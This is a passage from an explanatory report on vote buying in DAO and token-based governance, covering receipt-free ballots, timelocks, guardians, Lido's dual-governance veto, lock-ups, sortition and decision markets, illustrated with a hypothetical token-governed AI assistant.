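Under MACI, Cy could cheat the buyer only by secretly signing other messages. Key encumbrance prevents this, because trusted hardware holds the key and blocks any signature the buyer has ruled out. If the hardware creates the key before Cy registers it, the buyer can be sure that Cy has no copy of the key and will never replace it. The hardware's certificate then serves as the receipt, even though the vote is encrypted.

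The buyer can rely on the key only if it started out in trusted hardware. If Cy had ever controlled it alone, Cy might have kept a copy or already replaced it, and the buyer could not tell. Buterin acknowledged in the original post that MACI did not solve the problem of keys that start out in trusted hardware.

MACI's developers discussed variations of this attack. One described hardware that allows a single key change and certifies that no other is possible, so the buyer can safely take over the second key. Another thought the most serious attack was to pay voters to register the buyer's own public key. He or she considered the deposit a weak defence because the buyer could refund it as part of the bribe.

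Stronger cryptography alone doesn't help, because coercion-resistant voting systems also depend on secure registration. Juels and colleagues assume that each voter receives a secret credential without the buyer's interference and cannot later prove what happened during registration. Hacking Distributed argues that blockchains open to everyone cannot meet such conditions, because people create their own keys. The remark it cites from Juels and colleagues is about the vote counters' key, but their assumption about registration supports the same conclusion.

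If the voter and the buyer both know the whole key, however, the system can't tell them apart. *Revisiting Silent Coercion* (2026) considers this problem for an attacker who has copied a voter's credential without her knowledge. The voter can't be sure of casting the vote she wants, but she can still cancel the attacker's ballot. In a yes-or-no vote, this halves the attacker's gain, because changing a no to a yes shifts the gap between the two sides by two votes, while removing the no shifts it by one.

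### Proof of complete knowledge

A digital signature shows that someone can use a key, but the signature may come from hardware that signs under conditions set by a buyer. A proof of complete knowledge shows that the voter knows the whole key and can use it without restriction. Voters would have to give this proof for the key they register.

One method against vote buyers runs a program on trusted hardware that shows the voter the entire key and then certifies that it has done so. Another makes the voter use the key in a long calculation on chips built for mining cryptocurrency. Trusted hardware is too slow to finish the calculation in time, and the mining chips have no sealed area, so whoever runs them can read the key.

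Both methods require voters to own or rent suitable equipment. The first also relies on the chip's manufacturer, as the buyer's scheme does. With either method, a voter can still give the buyer a copy of the key, but the buyer can't be sure the voter won't use it too.

Buterin suggests a simpler check that people could do in person. The voter splits the private key into two numbers that add up to it. If the key were 100, the numbers might be 37 and 63. The voter seals each number in its own envelope and publishes a coded version of each. An official can use the codes to check that the two numbers add up to the registered key without learning the key. The official then opens one envelope and checks that the number inside matches its code.

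Someone who doesn't know the key can prepare one correct envelope, but not both. They can pick any number for the first and work out what the second code should be, but they won't know the number behind that code, so an official who opens one envelope at random catches them half the time. After ten rounds, each with a new split, a cheat has one chance in 1,024 of passing. The official must never open both envelopes from the same round, because the two numbers would reveal the key.

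### Registration with decoy credentials

In-person registration can also give voters decoy credentials to sell. In a private booth, a voter gets one real credential and several decoys that look the same, and only the voter knows which is real. A buyer who pays for a decoy can lock it in trusted hardware and cast a ballot with it, but that ballot does not count, and the voter can still vote with the real credential.

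Juels and colleagues show how a count can discard the decoy ballots without exposing the voter. Each ballot contains an encrypted credential, and the registrar publishes an encrypted list of the real ones. The counters shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credentials, so they learn whether a ballot has a match on the list but not whose ballot it is. The buyer can see how many ballots the counters rejected, but officials or honest voters can add invalid ballots to make this number uninformative.

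The drawback of this design is that the work of counting grows with the square of the number of voters, so 1,000 times as many voters means a million times as much work. Later designs are much faster. Voters also need a way to submit ballots anonymously, and a buyer must not control a majority of the counters.

Registration would be expensive for a global AI service. If each voter took 10 minutes of staff time, registering a million people would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 full-time employees. Registering an assembly of 1,000 users would take about 167 hours. Voters could keep their credentials for later elections, which would spread the cost over several votes.

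Everyone would also have to trust the registrars, who could secretly keep copies of the real credentials or tell a buyer which ones were decoys. A voter who used a decoy by accident would lose their vote, and the system couldn't simply warn them, because a buyer who tried the credential would see the same warning and learn that it was fake.

Even perfect secrecy wouldn't stop someone from buying the tokens themselves, so it helps most where each verified person has one vote.

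### Secrecy when voters answer to others

A secret ballot suits people who vote for themselves, but PSE warns that a delegate, who votes on behalf of others, could publicly support one option and secretly vote for another. It suggests keeping people's choice of delegate private while making the delegates' votes public, as most parliaments do. This protects ordinary members from pressure but lets bribed delegates prove that they voted as agreed.

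One feature that PSE compares is a compromise in which delegates reveal their votes only to the people they represent. This would do little against bribery, because a buyer could delegate a single token to a delegate and then see how that delegate voted.

Public votes also help members who don't have time to study every proposal, because they can see how a trusted expert voted and copy the vote. Few members of a DAO could judge a change to a model's reward weights without such help, so secret ballots might leave them less informed.

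Secrecy also makes investigations harder. The voting-bloc measure that Fábrega and colleagues developed relies on voting records, and AGV's rule for elections depends on knowing which votes came from a vote-buying platform. If nobody can prove how a vote seller voted, it is hard to show that the bought votes changed the result.

A hidden running total may also weaken a DAO's defence against a takeover. PSE discusses the attack on Compound, where members called on one another to vote no while the poll was open. It argues that secrecy would not have helped the attackers much, since they already knew how many votes they had and the other members never did. But with a visible total, defenders can see how many more votes they need, although attackers can too. At Compound, the yes votes surged so late that the public total gave defenders little time to act.

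Secrecy protects less and has greater drawbacks in a small body that oversees an AI company. If five overseers vote unanimously to release a model, the result reveals every vote. If they split three to two, their colleagues will probably know who was on each side. Users would have no way to find out which overseers had ignored a safety concern. Dal Bó's argument that public votes deter bribery applies here if the overseers have reputations to lose and somebody is paying attention.

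If votes are published, an overseer who hopes to keep the position, or to work for the company later, may be afraid to vote to delay a profitable launch. A long, non-renewable term and a ban on later employment by the company would ease this pressure while keeping the votes public.

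## Delays, vetoes and limits on what a vote can change

A secret ballot does not stop anyone from buying or renting voting tokens, so designers can also assume that a buyer will sometimes win and try to make winning less profitable.

Suppose an AI assistant has 100 million governance tokens worth $0.50 each, of which 10 million usually vote. A supplement seller would earn $100,000 a month if the assistant favoured its products, so it proposes that change. If all the usual voters oppose it, the seller needs just over 10 million votes to win. Buying that many tokens would cost about $5 million. Renting the votes would cost about $7,700, based on the ratio of rent to token value in Arbitrum's 2025 committee election.

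The purchase pays if:

chance of success × monthly gain × months until reversal > cost, including any loss on tokens held

With an 80% chance of success, the seller can expect to gain $480,000 if the change lasts six months and $40,000 if the holders reverse it after two weeks.

| How the seller gets the votes | Cost | Expected profit over six months | Expected profit over two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
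| Buys 10 million tokens and resells them for 10% less | $500,000 | −$20,000 | −$460,000 |
| Pays $10,000 each to five delegates who cast 6 million of the usual votes | $50,000 | $430,000 | −$10,000 |
| Rents 10 million votes | $7,700 | $472,300 | $32,300 |

The rental price is probably too low, because LobbyFi's bloc was about a tenth of the votes cast on Arbitrum, while this seller needs as many votes as everyone else combined. At ten times the price, renting would still be profitable over six months, but not over two weeks.

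The seller could also borrow the tokens. In *Proof of Stake*, Buterin describes lending platforms that let someone deposit Ether and borrow other tokens worth up to, say, half as much. The seller would need to deposit $10 million of Ether, but two weeks' interest at 5% a year would be only about $9,600. As with borrowed shares, the borrower loses nothing if the price falls.

Buterin also explains why owners sell their votes for so little. A voter gains by accepting a bribe when *B* > *D* × *p*, where *B* is the bribe, *D* is the voter's own loss if the decision passes, and *p* is the chance that this vote decides the outcome. If the decision would cut the token's price by 10%, a holder of 10,000 tokens stands to lose $500. With one chance in 1,000 of deciding the outcome, the holder's expected loss is 50 cents, compared with rent of about $7.70. The expected loss to all holders together is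 $5,000.

In 2021 Buterin thought such attacks were still rare because communities were close-knit, a few large holders knew one another, and markets for lending and bribery were immature. He expected communities to become less close-knit and these markets to mature. The rental markets and token attacks since 2024 support his prediction. He still regards token voting as open to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026).

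### Time to object

A timelock gives people time to notice a bought vote before it takes effect. In the example, the delay helps only if it lowers the seller's chance of success, because the six months begin when the change takes effect. Opponents would have to stop almost 99 out of 100 attempts to make renting unprofitable, but only about a sixth of attempts to make buying the tokens unprofitable.

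Most existing delays are short. Nine of the 24 DAOs with on-chain voting that Pahari and colleagues examined carried out decisions without a delay, and the rest waited one to three days. Buterin suggests delays as long as 90 days, so that users who dislike a decision can leave first. A hospital that used the assistant could switch suppliers in that time, but few ordinary users would follow the votes.

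A delay can also force an attacker to keep some tokens for longer. Many DAOs let anyone cancel a proposal if its author no longer holds enough tokens to submit one, but this only works if someone checks. Feichtinger and colleagues report that the first attacker at Indexed Finance sold the tokens before voting ended, so anyone could have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did.

Delays also slow repairs. If a vote to remove the seller's change has to wait two weeks, the seller earns another $50,000. The assistant's designers could avoid this by delaying new settings but letting a vote restore the previous setting at once. Some evidence supports favouring the existing setting. Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026) analysed 230,000 votes and found that voters who opposed the status quo were willing to pay significantly more for voting power. The option to restore a setting at once should expire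 after a few months, though, or a buyer could use it to undo an old reform.

Other rules deal with last-minute votes like those at Compound. On the last day of voting, Lido, which stakes Ether for its users, accepts only votes against a proposal. Three other DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. A buyer could get around the extension by reaching the quorum early and holding back the remaining votes until the end. Lido's rule prevents this, but it works only if opponents are paying attention.

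### Who buys the guardian?

A guardian, a person or group with the power to cancel a proposal, can stop a bought vote even when the buyer has a clear majority. The guardian of Venus, a lending service, cancelled a proposal to hand over the service's treasury even though most of the votes supported it. Pahari and colleagues found such a veto in 11 of the 24 DAOs that vote on the blockchain. Yuan Finance had a guardian but still lost money to an attack because the guardian did not act.

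Guardians can be bribed too. Suppose the assistant has seven guardians and any four can cancel a change. The seller needs four of them to do nothing, and could pay each up to about $118,000 and still expect to break even over six months. It would also be hard to tell a bribed guardian from a negligent one, as Yuan's may have been.

If any one guardian could cancel a change, the seller would have to bribe all seven to get a change through. But a rival could block every improvement to the assistant by bribing only one guardian. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a milder veto that only prolongs the vote, which gives opponents time to organise without letting the guardians overrule everyone else. They also suggest making vetoes expensive to discourage misuse.

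### A veto for the people affected

Lido gives its users a veto. They deposit Ether and receive a token called stETH, but only holders of a different token, LDO, can vote on changes to the service. Someone who bought enough LDO could pass a change that endangered the users' deposits.

Lido's *Dual Governance 101* explains how the veto works. An approved change normally waits four days, although another Lido guide says three. Users can object by locking their stETH in a special contract. If they lock 1% of the Ether deposited with Lido, the change waits at least five more days. The delay grows with the amount locked, up to 45 days at 10%. If 10% is still locked when the delay ends, a "rage quit" begins, and no change can take effect until the objectors have withdrawn their Ether.

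LDO holders approved the system in June 2025. According to *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, a discussion on Lido's forum, 5.35% of all LDO voted in favour and 0.01% voted against. Such low turnout suggests why users might want protection from the voters. But the veto does not cover Lido's treasury, so a buyer of LDO could still try to take that money.

Lido deliberately makes objecting burdensome. Users who have already asked to withdraw can add their claims to the protest, but a rage quit then locks those claims for 60 to 180 days, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*. An early analysis, *LDO+stETH dual governance*, argued for a high threshold because too strong a veto could destroy the service. LDO holders could always give users more power later, but users might veto any attempt to take it back. *Dual Governance*, a note by Lido's analysts, reports that two outside teams tested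 the chosen thresholds and found no significant new ways to attack Lido.

Attackers can still exploit vetoes. *Lido Current State and Protocol Upgrade into Dual Governance* warns that holders of 0.5% of LDO could block the motions that Lido handles through a faster process and might profit by betting against Lido's tokens.

The system's complexity creates further risks. Before launch, a reviewer found a flaw that would have let an attacker disrupt the veto at little cost, according to Certora's *The Double-Edged DAO Sword*. *DG weakness reported through Immunefi* describes another flaw, reported in 2025, that could have let anyone prolong a rage quit once it had begun and so block all changes. nikita.p (2025) announced the fix that September.

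Lido has an emergency committee of seven people. Any four can suspend the system, and any five can then switch off the users' veto. The committee's powers were due to end in June 2026, but a proposal sought to extend them for a year, partly because AI tools were finding software flaws faster. A buyer who controlled the LDO vote and five committee members could bypass the users' veto.

The same design could be used for the AI assistant, with subscribers able to object to changes. If it had 200,000 subscribers who each paid $20 a month, 2,000 objections would delay a change and 20,000 would block it until the objectors had left with their data. But a rival could open 2,000 accounts for $40,000 and use them to delay an urgent safety fix. Preventing this would require checking identities or counting only long-standing accounts. The design would also work only if subscribers noticed the change.

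### Locked tokens and higher quorums

Lock-ups expose buyers to any change in the token's price that their votes cause. Suppose the assistant counts only tokens whose owners agree not to sell them for six months after voting. If subscribers leave and the price falls by 30% in that time, the seller loses $1.5 million on its 10 million tokens, about three times its expected gain.

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study in the journal Management Science, calls this "targeted illiquidity" because it makes selling harder only for people who buy tokens to sway a vote. In its model, a large holder weighs the private benefit of a harmful proposal against the rising price of additional tokens and the loss on those already held. The most dangerous holder has a medium-sized stake, large enough to make a majority affordable but too small for the holder to bear most of the damage.

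The study also covers 570 DAOs between 2020 and 2024. Deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week at DAOs that rewarded people for locking tokens. This fits the model, but it is indirect evidence about vote buying, because the rewards were often payments that might have attracted deposits even if no one had wanted to buy votes.

Lock-ups may also make renting tokens more expensive. Owners who wanted 5% a year for tying up $5 million of tokens would charge about $125,000 for six months, which would still leave the seller a large profit. The price might not stay that high, either. Buterin points out that owners can hold a tradable substitute instead, as they do with Convex, and compares lock-ups to a newspaper's paywall, which people can easily get around. Lock-ups also do little against ordinary bribery, because someone whose tokens are already locked can still sell their vote.

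If the assistant required a quorum of 20 million yes votes, the seller would need all 20 million, and the rent would double to about $15,400. A quorum of 20 million votes of any kind would raise the price less, because the 10 million votes against the seller would count towards it. Opponents might then do better to stay at home.

A quorum that high would also block ordinary proposals, including one to reverse the seller's change, so the change might last longer and earn the seller more. Colebrander and Nave add that a quorum measured in tokens is a poor sign of commitment once people can rent votes for a small fraction of the tokens' value.

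### Drawing voters at random

Choosing voters by random draw, known as sortition, makes it harder to know in advance whose vote is worth buying. Buterin mentions sortition as one use for random numbers that anyone can check.

Suppose the assistant draws a panel of 101 people from 50,000 verified users for each decision and gives each member one vote. Buying or renting tokens no longer helps the seller. If it bribes 40% of the users in advance, it has about a 2% chance of getting a majority. On a panel of 11, the chance would be about 25%.

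However, the seller could wait until after the draw and publicly promise $1,000 to any panel member who proves they voted yes. Even if all 101 accepted, this would cost only $101,000, and the seller would not need to know their names because they would come forward to collect the money. Random selection therefore needs a ballot that prevents voters from proving how they voted, such as the one MACI aims to provide. The seller could also try to influence the draw itself.

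### Making voters pay for bad decisions

In a decision market, people bet on the effects of a proposal instead of voting on it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this system and called it futarchy. In *An Introduction to Futarchy*, Buterin (2014) saw DAOs as a good place to test new forms of governance.

Colebrander and Nave describe how MetaDAO applies this idea. For each proposal, it opens two markets in its token, one conditional on the proposal passing and the other on it failing. If the token's price is higher in the first market, the proposal passes. MetaDAO then cancels the trades in the other market and refunds the traders.

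Suppose traders think the assistant's token will be worth $0.45 with the seller's change and $0.50 without it. To win, the seller has to push the token's price with the change above $0.50. If it pays $0.51 for tokens worth $0.45, it loses 6 cents on each. A change that lasts six months is worth $600,000 to the seller, so it loses money overall only if other traders sell it more than 10 million tokens. If they sell it 1 million, the seller loses $60,000 on the tokens and still comes out $540,000 ahead. If the proposal fails, the seller gets its money back.

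Colebrander and Nave warn that one large trader can easily move prices in such thin markets, and they report irregular price jumps during past MetaDAO votes. But Temporal's *Futarchy as Trustless Joint Ownership* argues that decision markets protect small holders better than token votes do. That claim is more plausible in a busy market, where a buyer would have to pay many traders more than the tokens were worth to them.

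A decision market can also work perfectly and still approve a harmful change. If the seller offered the assistant a share of its profits, the token's price might rise even as the medical advice got worse. Buterin sees defining a goal as the main obstacle to futarchy, since people want more than a high token price. Butter, a project that uses decision markets to award grants, lets a DAO choose another measure and pays traders only after the results are known. The assistant could use the accuracy of its medical answers, but the seller might bribe whoever measures it.

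The proposal *Votes as buy orders* combines voting with betting by requiring anyone who votes yes to also offer to buy more tokens at slightly below the current price. If the seller casts 10 million yes votes with offers at $0.45 and the price then drops to $0.30, the seller could lose $1.5 million because other holders can sell it their tokens at $0.45. Renting votes would not avoid this loss, because whoever casts the votes must make the offers.

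This is one of the few defences that would make rented votes expensive, but it would also discourage honest people with little money from supporting a change. A reply to *Votes as buy orders* also points out that a proposal that seems certain to fail may sometimes pass, because nobody has a reason to risk money opposing it.

Buterin also discusses a harsher penalty for disastrous decisions. Users could copy the system and, in the new version, destroy the tokens used to vote for the attack. Users of a closed AI model could not do this, because they have no copy of the model.

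### Disclosure and second votes

Disclosure can warn people that a purchase is possible before it happens. Colebrander and Nave suggest that DAOs track how many votes are available to rent or borrow. In 2025 they estimated this number at about 75 million for Arbitrum, compared with the roughly 200 million an attacker would need to win reliably. The AI assistant could warn people whenever the number approached 10 million. Colebrander and Nave also suggest letting proposers say whether bought votes are welcome, although a buyer could ignore the answer.

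A second vote, like the one AGV proposed for Arbitrum elections, would make the seller rent votes again while its opponents were alert. But low rents weaken this defence too. If the seller had an 80% chance of winning the first vote and a 30% chance of winning the second, the seller would still expect to gain $144,000 over six months and would pay at most $15,400 in rent.

### Limiting how far a vote can go

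Another approach is to limit what a vote buyer gains by winning. Suppose a setting from 0 to 100 controls how strongly the assistant favours the seller's products, and each point is worth $1,000 a month to the seller. The assistant allows one vote a month on this setting.

| Largest change per vote | Expected gain in the first six months | Rent for six votes | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | $168,000 | $46,200 | $121,800 |
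| 1 point | $16,800 | $46,200 | −$29,400 |

Even the looser limit helps, because the seller has to win repeatedly, which gives opponents six chances to notice. But the strict limit would slow down honest improvements. The seller's gains also may not rise evenly with the setting. If the assistant starts naming the seller's brand first at 5 points, a small change may get the seller most of what it wants. Some settings, such as a sentence in the system prompt, have no numeric scale to limit.

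Buterin applies a similar limit to appointments. A stablecoin might use the median of prices reported by 13 people. If token holders can replace only one reporter a week, a hostile majority needs seven weeks to take control, and users have that long to leave. An AI service could protect a panel of safety testers in the same way.

Designers can also make some settings impossible to change by vote. Buterin cites the exchange Uniswap, whose token holders could change only a 0.05% fee and how the exchange distributed tokens. He also cites RAI, a stablecoin that planned to reduce its voters' powers over time. The assistant's designers could permanently ban it from making paid recommendations without labeling them as advertising.

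Buterin doubts that limiting what a vote can change can solve the whole problem, because the decisions that most need a vote, such as how to spend shared money, are often the ones most worth buying. A fixed rule may also become harmful when circumstances change, but if the company can rewrite it, the seller can try to influence the company instead.

### Decisions that no later vote can undo

The profitability test changes when a decision is permanent. If the assistant's holders vote to release its model weights, a competitor gets the whole benefit as soon as it has a copy. Suppose the copy is worth $2 million. With an 80% chance of success, the competitor can expect to gain $1.6 million, over 200 times the $7,700 rent. Reversing the vote the next day would not reduce that gain.

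Only measures that take effect before the weights are released can help. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a proposal to hold outgoing payments for a period such as 24 hours and cancel any that break preset rules. An AI service could hold the weights for much longer and require a second vote several months after the first. A veto held by a guardian or by users would also help, provided that no one can release the weights while an objection is open. But votes are so cheap to rent that renting them would stay profitable unless these measures stopped more than 99% of attempts, so it would be safer not to let rentable tokens decide the release.

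The same care should apply to votes that weaken the defences. The Term Labs attacker's proposal, for example, began by cutting the timelock to zero. A vote to shorten a delay should therefore take effect only after the full existing delay, and a guardian should be able to veto its own removal.

Many decisions are only partly reversible. Holders can restore an old system prompt in minutes, but that may be too late for someone who has already followed bad medical advice.

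| Defence | Against buying tokens | Against renting votes | Against bribing voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelock | Helps if the buyer must hold the tokens for longer | Weak unless someone can cancel the change | Weak unless someone can cancel the change |
| Guardian's veto | Strong if the guardians are honest and alert | Strong if the guardians are honest and alert | Weaker, because the buyer can bribe guardians too |
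| Users' veto | Strong if users notice in time | Strong if users notice in time | Strong if users notice in time |
| Token lock-up | Strong, because the buyer bears a fall in price | Weak if owners can sell substitutes | Weak, because owners can still sell a ballot |
| Higher quorum | Can raise the cost, but makes reversal harder | Adds little to a low price | Can force the buyer to recruit people who rarely vote |
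| Random draw of verified people | Removes the benefit of buying tokens | Removes the benefit of renting votes | Weak without a receipt-free ballot |
| Decision market | Strong only if many people trade | Leaves no votes to rent | Leaves no ballots to sell, but a buyer can pay traders |
| Votes as buy orders | Strong if the decision lowers the token's price | Strong if the decision lowers the token's price | Raises the bribe that voters will want |
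| Disclosure and a second vote | Can reveal large purchases | Helps if the rental is public | Misses private bribes |
| Limit on each change | Reduces the gain from each vote | Works only if the limit is strict | Reduces the gain from each vote |
| Setting beyond the reach of votes | Strong, but the buyer may turn to the company | Strong, but the buyer may turn to the company | Strong, but the buyer may turn to the company |
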